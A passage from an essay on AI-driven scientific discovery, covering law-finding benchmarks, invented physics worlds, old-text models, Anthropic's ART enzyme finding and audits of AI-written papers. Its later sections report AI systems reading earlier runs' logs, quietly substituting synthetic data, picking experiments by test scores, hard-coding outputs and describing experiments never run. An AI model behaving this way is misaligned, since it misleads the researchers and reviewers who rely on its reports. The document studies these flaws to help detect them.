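The models also had to decide which formula to submit. Huang and colleagues recovered the formulas that each model had tried and scored them on the held-back data. For GPT-5.4-mini, the best formula scored 14 points higher on average than the one it submitted. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was only 3 or 4 points. Some of the difference comes from hindsight, because the models could not see the held-back data when they chose. The evidence that the leading models propose better laws than they select is therefore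 weak.

The evidence is stronger for GPT-5.4-mini, which also had to choose among five of its own finished formulas. In 60 percent of cases, it passed over a formula that was at least as good in both fit and validity and better in one of them. The model's lack of access to the held-back data is unlikely to explain all of these choices, since it could have checked many of the requirements without that data. A person who picks the best formula from such a list supplies judgement that the model lacked.

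GPT-5.4-mini also judged validity and structure, including for its own submissions. Five experts judged a sample of the same submissions without seeing its decisions. Their majority view matched 92 percent of its validity verdicts and two thirds of its structure scores, and nearly all the remaining structure scores differed by one step on a five-step scale. The model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. The tested models ran at medium reasoning settings with 30 turns per problem, so their scores are not an upper limit on what they could do.

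### Invented worlds

Wiemann and colleagues built 22 simulated worlds whose physics differs from ours. In some, gravity weakens unusually quickly with distance, or a force periodically reverses direction. Others contain invisible particles or extra dimensions. A language model investigates each world by placing particles and choosing when to measure how they move. After a fixed number of rounds, it submits a written explanation of the physics and a program that predicts the particles' motion. It passes if the predictions are accurate enough and another language model gives the explanation at least 90 percent of the available marks.

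In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26 percent of worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22 percent on one attempt and 36 percent within five. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, passed only 1 percent on one attempt, so scores even a few months old may be a poor guide to current models. Both leading models did worst in worlds where something important was hidden, such as invisible particles or a third type of particle.

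The study also tested whether the models chose useful experiments. The two leading models did worse when the simulator placed the particles at random than when they placed the particles themselves. Recall of known laws would not produce that difference. However, GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after about four rounds, while its predictions kept getting more accurate. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that it settled on one type of law early and then only adjusted the numbers. In another failed run, a model missed a force that changed over time because it had measured at too few moments.

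Models can still use some kinds of recall in the invented worlds. Physicists have written about rapidly fading forces, invisible matter and extra dimensions for decades, so a model can draw on those ideas even if it has never seen the particular combination. The prompt also includes a useful warning that the laws "may differ from those in our own" universe, which scientists facing a real anomaly don't get. Astronomers in the 19th century had no way to know beforehand whether an oddity in a planet's orbit required a new theory. They explained one in Uranus's orbit by predicting an unseen planet, Neptune, but the same approach failed for Mercury, whose orbit needed a new theory of gravity.

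ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, ran a similar test and described it in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). Its system, Albert, uses several copies of a language model to propose hypotheses and to choose and run experiments in five virtual worlds, which cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world has around five hidden rules and three to six instruments, and Albert has up to 24 hours to investigate it.

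In June 2026, GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every rule in the world of cause and effect, and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in any of the other three worlds. These results overstate the models' ability, because ARIA reports the best of three runs and does not deduct points for false rules. A model that proposed five true rules and twenty false ones would get full marks. ARIA also keeps the rules secret so that they don't end up in future training text, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether the rules resemble known science.

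In early runs, some agents sometimes tried to read logs or shared folders from earlier attempts, when these were visible, instead of doing experiments. ARIA does not consider this irrational, since old logs are useful evidence and nothing in the set-up ruled them out. But it made the runs worthless as independent tests, so ARIA isolated them from one another. Reading an old log has the same effect as recalling a law learned in training, except that researchers can see and remove the log but not the law.

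ARIA also warns that a test world designed with help from language models may suit other language models. The same concern applies to LLM-SRBench and SciLaws-Bench, where language models proposed the invented terms. If one model proposes a term as plausible, another will probably try it.

### Models trained only on old text

Invented laws are easier to keep out of training text than real ones, but they are also simpler than the discoveries people most want to know about. To test a model on a historical discovery, researchers must make sure it doesn't already have the answer, and instructions are not enough to do this. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of language models in economic forecasting, cites research in which models recalled past economic figures even when told to respect an earlier cutoff date. It also cites a finding that telling a model to ignore what it has learned leaves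 a 52 percent gap to true ignorance.

The alternative is to train a model only on old text. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested using text up to 1911 to see whether a model could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in the news article *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs") that several teams have since built such models and that their results so far fall well short.

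The Einstein Test turns this idea into a formal procedure. A committee of experts picks a past breakthrough and assembles what people knew before it. The system may learn only from that material, and the testers give it the problem scientists faced at the time. It can request experiments, and the testers supply any results that people could have obtained in that period. To pass, the system must produce a theory equivalent to or better than the historical one. The rules do not yet specify how much time a system gets or how many breakthroughs it has to reproduce.

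The choice of cutoff year greatly affects how much of the discovery is left for the model to make. Einstein had the central idea of general relativity in 1907, when he realized that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight. In 1911 he used it to calculate how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight. A model trained on text up to the end of 1911 could therefore start with several of Einstein's steps, while one trained on text up to 1900 would have none of them.

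Michael Hla, an independent researcher, chose 1900 as the cutoff for his model Machina Mirabilis. According to Zhang, he wanted to see whether it could produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. Hla gave the model descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. The model mostly failed, producing plausible-sounding physics that imitated its sources, although one output included the idea that light breaks up into many independent pulses.

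That answer is weak evidence of discovery, although it resembles Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in packets of energy. Isaac Newton had argued two centuries earlier that light consists of particles, so text from before 1900 already contained a similar idea. Einstein also proposed that a packet's energy depends on the light's frequency, which explains why faint blue light can free electrons when bright red light cannot. A modern reader who knows the right answer can easily read it into a vague sentence. The lift was a more direct hint, because Einstein himself used it to develop general relativity and it dates from after the cutoff.

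Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) released a larger model in April 2026, trained on text from before 1931. They measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Events after the cutoff were more surprising, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, as one would expect if the model had not read about them. They also gave it programming problems in Python, a language from the 1990s, with a few worked examples. With 100 attempts at each problem, it wrote some correct short programs. Its training text predates Python, so it must have learned enough of the language from the examples. This is some of the clearest evidence that a language model can go beyond its training text, though writing a short program is still far from finding a new law.

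### Leaks and small models

Levine and colleagues are too optimistic in describing models like theirs as "contamination-free by construction". Zhang reports that the 1930 model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Old documents often carry the wrong date, and libraries introduce errors when they digitize them. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) traces one leak to journals and other serials that began before 1913 and continued for years afterwards. The catalogue gave a single date for each series, so later volumes passed the filter. The researchers add that more general traces of later times, such as modern social values, are hard to detect because nobody knows exactly which questions would reveal them.

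A small leak of later text into the training data might not matter for a vocabulary test, but it could ruin a test of whether a model can discover general relativity, because a single misdated encyclopedia article could contain the answer. Researchers would therefore need to search the training text carefully before counting a success as a discovery. Such a search is possible for a model trained on old books, but outsiders usually cannot search the training text of a commercial model.

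Failures are also hard to interpret because these models are small. Levine and colleagues' model has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a similar model for Polish, lists two others: Ranke-4B, with 4 billion parameters and 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, and TypewriterLM, with about 7 billion parameters and 54 billion tokens. Leading modern models train on trillions of tokens. *A Language Model from 1913* also found that an old-text model's score on a modern test depends strongly on whether the language of the questions suits it, so some failures may come from the wording. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differed enormously on the invented worlds, and the gap between a 13-billion-parameter model trained on old books and a leading system is probably much wider. Few people would have expected such small models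 to rediscover relativity, and the old-text experiments so far show that they do not.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that the main obstacle is the kind of reasoning language models can do, rather than their size. In *LLMs can’t jump* (2026), he divides reasoning into three kinds. Induction finds general rules in many examples, deduction works out what follows from given premises, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Einstein had too little data to reach general relativity by induction, and he could not have deduced its axioms because deduction had to start from them. Zahavy concludes that the theory required abduction, and that language models are structurally incapable of the leap it involves. He thinks models would need something closer to physical experience, such as realistic simulations of the world.

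Zahavy's account of Einstein is persuasive, but it does not show that a language model can't reason the same way. Training a model by induction does not by itself limit it to induction, because what a system learns to do can differ from how it was trained. In the invented worlds, the leading models sometimes proposed and tested an explanation that no one had given them, which looks like a modest form of abduction. Their repeated failures with hidden particles and extra dimensions are better evidence for Zahavy's view, since those worlds require a model to propose something it cannot observe directly.

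Mathematics provides evidence that does not depend on keeping old answers out of the training text. Zhang reports that in May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. No model could have recalled that disproof, because nobody had written it. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told reporters it was a real conceptual advance and that the AI had introduced some small new abstractions rather than relying on brute force. But he also said it had combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. Researchers can rule out recall of a new result like this one and still not know how much of the reasoning behind it was already in print.

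## How much of a discovery comes from the people who set it up?

Nobody can measure exactly how much of a discovery comes from people rather than the program, but for a simple law we can estimate how much of the search people did before the program started. Researchers can also withhold one kind of help at a time and see how much worse the program does.

### Counting choices in bits

One bit of information halves the number of possible answers, so picking one answer out of eight takes three bits, and picking one out of N takes log₂N bits.

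BACON received only distance and period when it looked for Kepler's third law, but Kepler had many other quantities to consider. Suppose he had 20 quantities, including each planet's brightness and the tilt of its orbit. Suppose every candidate law has the form XᵃYᵇ = constant, where X and Y are any two of the 20 quantities and a and b are nonzero whole numbers from −3 to 3.

Twenty quantities make 190 pairs. Each pair allows 36 combinations of exponents but only 14 distinct laws, because many combinations express the same law. For example, if D/P is constant, so are D²/P² and P/D.

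| Choice | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Which two quantities | 190 | 7.6 |
| Which law connects them | 14 | 3.8 |
| Both together | 2,660 | 11.4 |

A person who names distance and period therefore supplies about two thirds of the answer, and the program finds the other third.

This figure is an illustration, because it depends on the list we assumed. With five quantities the human share falls to 47 percent, and with 100 it rises to 76 percent. If the exponents can go up to 10, each pair has 126 possible laws and the share is 52 percent. The list may also contain more than one right pair. If it includes each planet's average speed, distance times speed squared and period times speed cubed are both constant. Both are Kepler's law in another form, so picking a useful pair takes only 6.0 bits.

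The count also treats every pair as equally likely. An astronomer who already saw an even chance that the law connected distance and period would gain only one bit from being told that it did.

Inventing a quantity is harder than picking one from a list. We can count some inventions, such as the products and ratios of the original 20 quantities, which bring the list to 400. Picking the right pair then takes 16.3 bits. But no such list would contain energy, which AI-Newton had to build up term by term. Nobody can count the quantities that people have yet to think of, so the estimate fails for the discoveries that most need a new idea.

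### Withholding one kind of help

Experiments can estimate the value of some kinds of help without an assumed list. *AutoSR* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark by Matsubara and colleagues that adds irrelevant variables to symbolic-regression problems and draws the data from realistic ranges. A program that does well on the original problems but badly on these was relying on someone to choose the relevant variables.

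Irrelevant columns make the search longer and create false leads. If the spring table included the room's temperature, the time of day and the spring's age, a program would have ten pairs of columns to compare instead of one. A column of random numbers has a 1 in 60 chance of rising or falling steadily over five readings, which is the kind of pattern BACON's rules look for. Still, the right columns are always in the table, so a test like this can't show whether a program would notice that one was missing.

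PhysGym, a set of 97 interactive physics problems, varies how much a language model is told beforehand. For the spring, one level might describe the apparatus and name the variables, while another might call them x₁ and x₂. The difference in scores estimates how much the description helped. Hiding the names removes legitimate background knowledge along with the chance of recall, as it did in LLM-ACES, so this comparison seems to separate prior knowledge from the ability to discover less cleanly than Wiemann and colleagues think. They also point out that PhysGym still identifies the variables the model can control and requires a formula in those variables.

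The model gets less information in the researchers' own invented worlds. It receives no list of relevant features, and the measurements include 5 percent noise. But it can use a fitting tool to find the best numbers for any formula it proposes, so it mainly has to supply the formula's form. Choosing their own experiments helped the two leading models but added almost nothing for open-source models, which did about as well when the simulator placed the particles at random.

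How much noise harms performance depends on the method. Slight noise halved the scores of leading models on NewtonBench, but *OptScientist* (Ma, Liang and Zhu, 2026) reports a system that performed well despite noise in its input variables. The system trains a neural network to smooth the data before looking for a formula. The two tests use different problems, so they don't show which approach is better.

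OptScientist also works without a kind of help that most programs receive. In many scientific laws, a system behaves as if it were maximizing or minimizing some quantity. Snell's law, for example, follows from light taking the quickest path between two points. A person normally has to guess which quantity matters, but OptScientist infers it from the outcomes alone. On 99 simulated problems based on physics equations, it fully recovered the ranking of outcomes in 88 when there was a fixed set of outcomes to choose from, and in 78 when the outcomes could vary continuously.

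That removes a person's guess about nature but not the program's scoring rule. Ma and colleagues decided that a good formula gives the observed outcome a higher score than the alternatives, and that the simplest of the nearly best formulas wins. They also told the program in advance that something was being optimized. AutoSR relies less on a fixed scoring formula, because a language model reviews and scores each candidate, but a person still writes the question, explains the variables and sets the criterion for a good answer. Experiments can replace the scoring rule, but the program will still need some way to rank its candidates.

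### When the testers know the answer

The choice of problem is another, easily overlooked kind of help. In *Pre-Registered Genesis Accounting for Recursive Self-Improvement*, Mao and Zou (2026) tried to count the operations their program had made for itself. The program chains up to two of nine basic operations, such as squaring, inverting and taking logarithms. A chain counts as a new operation only if it explains at least 99.9 percent of the variation in held-back data and no operation in a standard list does.

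The program's first success came from the light hydrogen gives off. Each visible wavelength, λ, corresponds to an energy level with a whole number n, according to the formula 1/λ = R(1/4 − 1/n²), where R is a constant. The program found that the data depended on 1/n², which was not in the standard list.

An audit then found that the researchers had used this same formula to calculate n from the wavelengths. For the red line at 656 nanometres, the formula gives a value very close to 3, which they rounded to 3. The program had therefore found a pattern that the researchers had put into the table, as BACON.4 apparently did with its planets. Mao and Zou repeated the test with values of n from spectroscopists' labels. The result held, and a formula fitted to levels up to 7 predicted levels 8 and 9 to within about one part in a million.

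The repaired result is sound, but the program contributed little to it. Nine operations allow at most 90 chains of one or two steps, so choosing one takes at most 6.5 bits of information. The standard list contained the inverse and the square but not the inverse square. If it had included the inverse square, the program would have received no credit for inventing anything. The program's second success was a form of Kepler's law, but the researchers disclose that they calculated the orbit sizes by assuming Newtonian conservation of energy.

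Mao and Zou acknowledge that whoever chose these two problems knew the textbook answers. They therefore had a mechanical procedure pick twelve data sets from various fields, which gave 34 pairs of variables. The program found no formula, old or new, that met the standard for any pair. This is some of the most direct evidence of how much the choice of problem matters. A person who picks hydrogen already knows that a simple law exists there. Most pairs of columns in real data probably have no exact law connecting them, so the result doesn't show that the program missed 34 laws.

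### Many attempts and one report

People can also shape a result after the program has finished, by choosing which run to report. Suppose a search through random numbers has a 5 percent chance of producing a formula that passes the test. If a team runs 20 independent searches, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64 percent.

If a program has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a false formula from a data set that contains no law, then 20 independent searches of such data sets have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one. With 100 searches, the chance is 99.4 percent. A reader who sees only the successful formula from the 20 searches will think there was a 1 in 20 chance of getting it by luck, when luck was more likely than not to produce one. Even if one of the 20 data sets does contain a law and the program always finds it, the other 19 will produce about one false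 formula on average.

A single search can contain many attempts too. Testing all 2,660 candidate laws in the Kepler example at the 5 percent level would produce about 133 false ones. Reducing the expected number to 0.05 would require a test that a false law passes by chance only once in about 53,000 tries. The team needs to know how many candidates it tried to make that correction, and readers need the same number to check it.

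Language models make this problem worse because they make it easy to try many times. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that AI can now generate far more hypotheses than people can reliably check, and that this could hinder science instead of advancing it. A success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how the problems were chosen. AutoSR, for example, recovered all nine equations in its published test, including three that none of twelve earlier systems had recovered. But Zhang and colleagues had selected the nine from two larger collections, and they have not yet tested how reliably the system repeats its successes. The system does save its failed attempts along with its reasoning, so its users could count them.

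Preregistration limits this kind of selection because researchers publish their question, data, pass mark and number of attempts before they see any results. If they register 20 searches and one succeeds, readers know to apply a stricter standard. Researchers can also register a single follow-up test on new data. In the example, the 20 searches produce a false formula 64 percent of the time. That formula has a 5 percent chance of passing the new test, so the overall risk falls to about 3 percent.

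A team can still run its searches in private and preregister only the one that worked. Preregistration also doesn't remove the help that people gave before the run. Mao and Zou fixed their counting rules in advance and still gave the program a circular variable. An open-ended search has no hypothesis to register, because the point is to find something nobody expected. The team can instead register its procedure and computing budget, then register a specific hypothesis for the follow-up.

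### The enzyme family that Claude's agents found

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 AI agents had found an unusual system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The company named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In ART, the gene for this enzyme sits beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude found it "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

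*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the team gave agents running Claude Mythos 5 one research brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a large database. Some agents planned and carried out tasks while others reviewed the work. They worked for 21.5 hours without human input, opening new tasks as they went.

All five inputs from the spring example appear here too.

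| Input | What people did | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Chose reverse transcriptases as the test case | Noticed the repeats beside the gene |
| Data | Supplied a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters | Picked out about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme and read raw DNA |
| Search space | Asked for new systems involving the enzyme | Decided which leads to follow |
| Scoring rule | Trained the model | Scored 3,564 candidate families of partner genes |
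| Stopping and reporting | Reviewed the reports, tested ART in the laboratory and announced it | Wrote 19 reports |

The arithmetic used for Kepler's law also gives a rough estimate of how much people and the agents each contributed. Naming the enzyme cut 1.9 billion clusters to 200,000, which is 13.2 bits. The agents narrowed those to 19 reports, which is another 13.4 bits, and choosing one of the 19 adds 4.2. If people made the final choice as well as naming the enzyme, they supplied 57 percent of the total.

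That number is not very meaningful, though. A report covers a family of systems, not a single cluster, so the stages don't use the same units. Biologists have also known for decades that reverse transcriptases are useful, so 13 bits greatly overstates the contribution of choosing them. Most importantly, the count leaves out the noticing of the repeats, because nobody had listed repeats as a feature to look for.

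The best evidence for the agents' contribution is that they noticed the repeat arrays. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary software for searching sequence databases sorts genes by features that people specify in advance, so it misses other kinds of oddities. Experts can spot these oddities but can't read billions of sequences. The transcripts show that one agent was reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeat pattern "by eye". According to Constantin, the agent then counted the repeats, checked whether any known system had the same pattern, and looked for earlier papers on it.

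Training is the human contribution that is easiest to overlook. Anthropic says it built a single team to do everything "from training Claude in biology to running experiments in the lab". CRISPR also began as a strange row of repeats in bacterial DNA, so training that covers CRISPR gives a model good grounds for singling out another such row. A human biologist would have the same background. But the "one research brief", like BACON's two columns, was only what people supplied on the day of the run.

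Calling the discovery a "system" also overstates it. Anthropic's scientists showed that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8 percent of the viral RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the array is evidently active. But Constantin reports that the team has not shown that the enzyme works or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what ART does.

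Anyone can count the repeats in the sequence, so they aren't a false positive produced by testing thousands of candidates. The size of the search is more of a reason to doubt the suggestion that ART might be important, because a search this large will turn up many oddities that do nothing of interest. Anthropic describes the work as coming from "one of our first research programs", so readers would also need the results of the other programs to know how often such searches succeed.

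### Whose discovery was it?

Some biologists objected to calling ART a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post in which one biologist argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who said such systems "are really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". He pointed out that four of the ART paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

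Others were more favourable. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing". Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told reporters that something had really changed, because an agent had taken a broad instruction and judged for itself what mattered in the data. He added that most of the work still lies in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

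The critics are right that ART's function is the more important question, but their standard for a discovery is too strict. The people who first noticed CRISPR's repeats did not know what the repeats did, and biologists still count that observation as part of CRISPR's discovery. "Claude found an unexplained pattern" seems a fair description. Finkelstein's point about expertise is harder to assess, because the researchers could have contributed much through the model's training and little during the run.

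Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, raised a more serious problem. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He had used Claude in that work and kept drafts of his dissertation on a private account, and he describes Anthropic's result as "essentially the same finding". He doesn't accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and says he can't prove that Anthropic used it. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous" implies. Anthropic denies that it learned from his conversations.

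This dispute is about both who saw the pattern first and whether the agents found it independently. Even if Mestre saw it first, the agents could still have found it on their own. If his drafts had reached the model through training, the result could be recall, and the account of the run would contain hidden curation. There is no public evidence that this happened. Mestre's work is unpublished, so outsiders can't compare the two findings, and they can't search Claude's training data either. Dated drafts from Mestre could settle who was first, but only Anthropic has the records to settle whether Claude recalled the result.

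### Human discoverers inherit their variables too

One possible objection is that this standard is unfair, because human discoverers also depend on other people's preparation. Kepler inherited the ideas of distance and period from earlier astronomers and got his best data from Brahe. A doctoral student may receive a problem, a data set and a method from a supervisor and still get credit for the result. 4gravitons' *AI Can’t Do Science…And Neither Can Other Humans* (2025) makes a similar point about goals. If someone tells an AI only to do "good physics" and it proposes hypotheses that the person had never considered, it would be awkward to insist that the AI was merely solving that person's problem.

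Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, also defend giving AI credit. They argue that discovery depends on successfully dealing with a gap in what people know, and that a discoverer doesn't need particular mental capacities, such as a general understanding of the field. If so, whether Claude understands biology doesn't settle whether it discovered ART.

These arguments answer anyone who thinks that human help rules out discovery by a machine, but they are weaker as a defense of BACON. Astronomers had used distance and period for generations without knowing that this law connected them. Copernicus had published reasonably good distances 75 years before Kepler found the law, so having the right variables cannot by itself explain Kepler's success. BACON was in a very different position, because its builders chose those two variables for it on the basis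 of already knowing the law.

By this standard, ART is a better case than BACON. The people who chose reverse transcriptases did not know this array existed, unless Mestre's work reached the model.

Further tests would help show how far to trust the next search, which may come with different help, whereas deciding who deserves credit won't. Anthropic could run the same brief ten more times and count how often the agents report ART. If they reported it in most of those runs, luck would be a poor explanation for the first result. Anthropic could then give the agents an enzyme family that its biologists know little about. If that search found nothing of comparable interest, the choice of reverse transcriptases probably mattered more than the phrase "high-level direction" suggests.

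## What does an AI-written paper leave out?

We know how one of Anthropic's agents noticed the ART repeats because people read its transcripts. Scientific papers rarely include such a record. They describe a question, a method and a result, and readers have to trust that the result came from that method.

### From idea to manuscript

The best-known AI scientist system is The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI. According to Sakana AI's history of the project, people wrote the starting code for the first version, in 2024. Version 2, released in 2025, writes its own starting code.

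In version 2, a language model proposes ideas and writes a plan for each. The system turns a plan into code, runs it and tries variations, building a tree of experiments. It first gets a basic version working, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and removes parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter. Along the way, a language model compares the experiments and picks the most promising. Another writes the paper from summaries of all these stages. The developers also built an automated reviewer that scores finished papers.

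Information is lost at nearly every step of producing an AI-written paper. The paper omits the ideas the system dropped and the runs that crashed. When the system picks one experiment, the paper leaves out the others and how many there were. The model that writes the text works from summaries, so it can describe a method that differs from the code. A reviewer who has only the manuscript can't see any of this. The missing information is in the trace log, the full record of what the system ran, tried and discarded.

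### The paper that passed peer review

In 2025 a paper by version 2 of The AI Scientist passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) describes it as the first fully AI-generated paper, to the company's knowledge, to pass the peer review that human scientists go through. According to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), *Nature* published the research on the system in March 2026.

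The Decoder's *AI-generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal* reports that people still supplied the topic and selected the most promising papers to submit. They submitted three, and the workshop accepted one, which Sakana AI then withdrew as agreed beforehand. Workshops typically accept 60 to 70 percent of submissions, compared with 20 to 30 percent for main conferences. The company acknowledged that none of the three papers met its own standard for the main conference.

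The system can write a paper that passes workshop review, but the acceptance is weak evidence about its typical paper, because people had already set aside the ones they thought weaker. Even after that selection, one acceptance out of three is below the usual workshop rate, though three papers are too few to conclude much. The builders of another system also disclosed their failures. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* reports that three of the four research ideas they tried failed and the fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research with AI as the main author.

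### Four tests for hidden flaws

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, another open-source system, for flaws that a reader of their papers would probably miss. They invented a task so that the systems could not recall an answer from training text. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule accepts or rejects. For example, a rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The system must develop a method that learns the rule from labelled examples.

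One test examined how AI systems choose benchmarks, the standard data sets on which researchers compare methods. Each system had to choose four of 20 data sets. It saw a random code name for each, along with the best existing score, which was higher for easier sets. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 runs, and in 82.4 percent of them it took the first four data sets on the list, even though the researchers shuffled the list every time. A random choice would do that about once in 4,845 runs. The AI Scientist favoured easy data. It made 47.1 percent of its choices from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18.0 percent when the researchers hid the existing scores. A high existing score is harder to beat, so this may not have been an attempt to look good. But readers who see four benchmarks in a paper will assume they were chosen for a reason.

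To test for data leakage, in which a system uses the test answers while developing its method, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels. Even a method that has learned the rule perfectly will then agree with only about 80 or 70 percent of the labels, so a much higher score is suspicious. They found no sign that either system had used the test answers. According to a summary of Kasirzadeh's talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (2025), the systems did use them, but Luo and colleagues' results don't support that.

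In five of its 20 test runs, The AI Scientist used only part of the data or generated its own, and its papers did not always mention this. It reported 100 percent accuracy in three of those runs and 97 percent in a fourth. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs and disclosed it in neither. In one of them, it wrote in its log that synthetic data would make prototyping faster. That is a reasonable shortcut for a first trial, but not disclosing it made the paper misleading.

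Other studies have found similar substitutions. *PRBench* (2026) asked agents to reproduce physics papers. In a typical substitution, an agent writes a plausible simulation, runs into errors, and then fills the output file with hard-coded values or hand-fitted curves instead of finding the fault. The file has the right format, so the problem is hard to spot from the result alone. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tested several kinds of misconduct and found failure rates above 80 percent for some and zero for others, so a single honesty score for such systems would not mean much. Instructions don't reliably prevent the problem. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) notes that papers written by its system described supplementary experiments that never took place, although the writing agent had explicit instructions not to include any.

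Luo and colleagues also tested whether the systems would report whichever measure of success made them look best. They defined two equally reasonable accuracy measures, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours, and then altered the test data so that one came out lower. Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order of the instructions. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that one in all 20 runs, whether or not it gave the better score. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist reported neither in 30 to 60 percent of runs, depending on the setting, and substituted measures of its own. These choices look arbitrary rather than dishonest, but a reader could not tell which they were from the finished paper.

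The most serious flaw was choosing experiments after seeing their test results. Test data should be used only once, to grade the finished method, but in both systems the model that picks the best experiment can see the test scores. The researchers took five candidates from each of 20 projects and reversed only their test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result.

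| How often the system picked the candidate | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2, best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |

If the systems had ignored the test scores, these percentages would have stayed about the same. A paper from either system may therefore present a score as a result on unseen data even though the system used that score to choose the method. This is the same problem as reporting the best of 20 searches. In ordinary projects the three kinds of score usually agree, so the inflation is probably smaller than this artificial reversal suggests.

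### What logs and code add

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find these flaws as an auditor. For each flaw, it examined 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. With the paper alone, it was right 51.4 percent of the time, about the same as chance. With the trace logs and code as well, it was right 74.0 percent of the time. It caught 78 percent of the flawed projects instead of 47 percent, and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the sound ones instead of 44 percent.

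The researchers had planted some of the flaws themselves, including the data leakage, so those cases may be easier to detect than natural ones. But logs and code improved accuracy for all four flaws, by 15 to 35 percentage points. A better auditor would probably gain even more from the logs and code. It could do much less with the paper alone, because a paper that reports only one of five experiments contains no trace of the other four.

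Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Readers of Lenat's thesis on AM and of the Eureqa article lacked this kind of evidence, so critics had to reconstruct what the programs did.

### Checking papers claim by claim

*FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, measures how many of a paper's individual claims fail when checked against its code. A coding agent lists every numerical result and figure in the paper, compares each with the code, and runs the code where reading it isn't enough. Across 6,978 claims in 144 papers, the agent confirmed 50.0 percent, could not check 28.8 percent, and judged 21.2 percent to be fabricated.

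| Source of papers | Year | Claims confirmed (%) | Claims nobody could check (%) | Claims judged fabricated (%) | Papers with a fabrication (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 2024 | 82.5 | 3.6 | 13.9 | 43.3 |
| MLR-Agent | 2025 | 41.7 | 7.4 | 50.9 | 50.0 |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2025 | 19.8 | 68.5 | 11.7 | 59.3 |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 2025 | 30.0 | 16.5 | 53.6 | 81.5 |
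| FARS | 2026 | 97.9 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 10.0 |

One Agents4Science submission reports a success rate of 85.5 percent, plus or minus 4.5, defined as the share of trials that reached a goal. Its code generated the results by adding random variation to a fixed value of 0.85, without running any such trials.

"Fabricated" is too strong a word for some of the other cases. Chen and colleagues use it for any mismatch between the paper and the code or its results, including programming errors and wrongly implemented formulas. Wrongly implemented formulas account for about a quarter of the mismatches in experimental procedure, the largest category.

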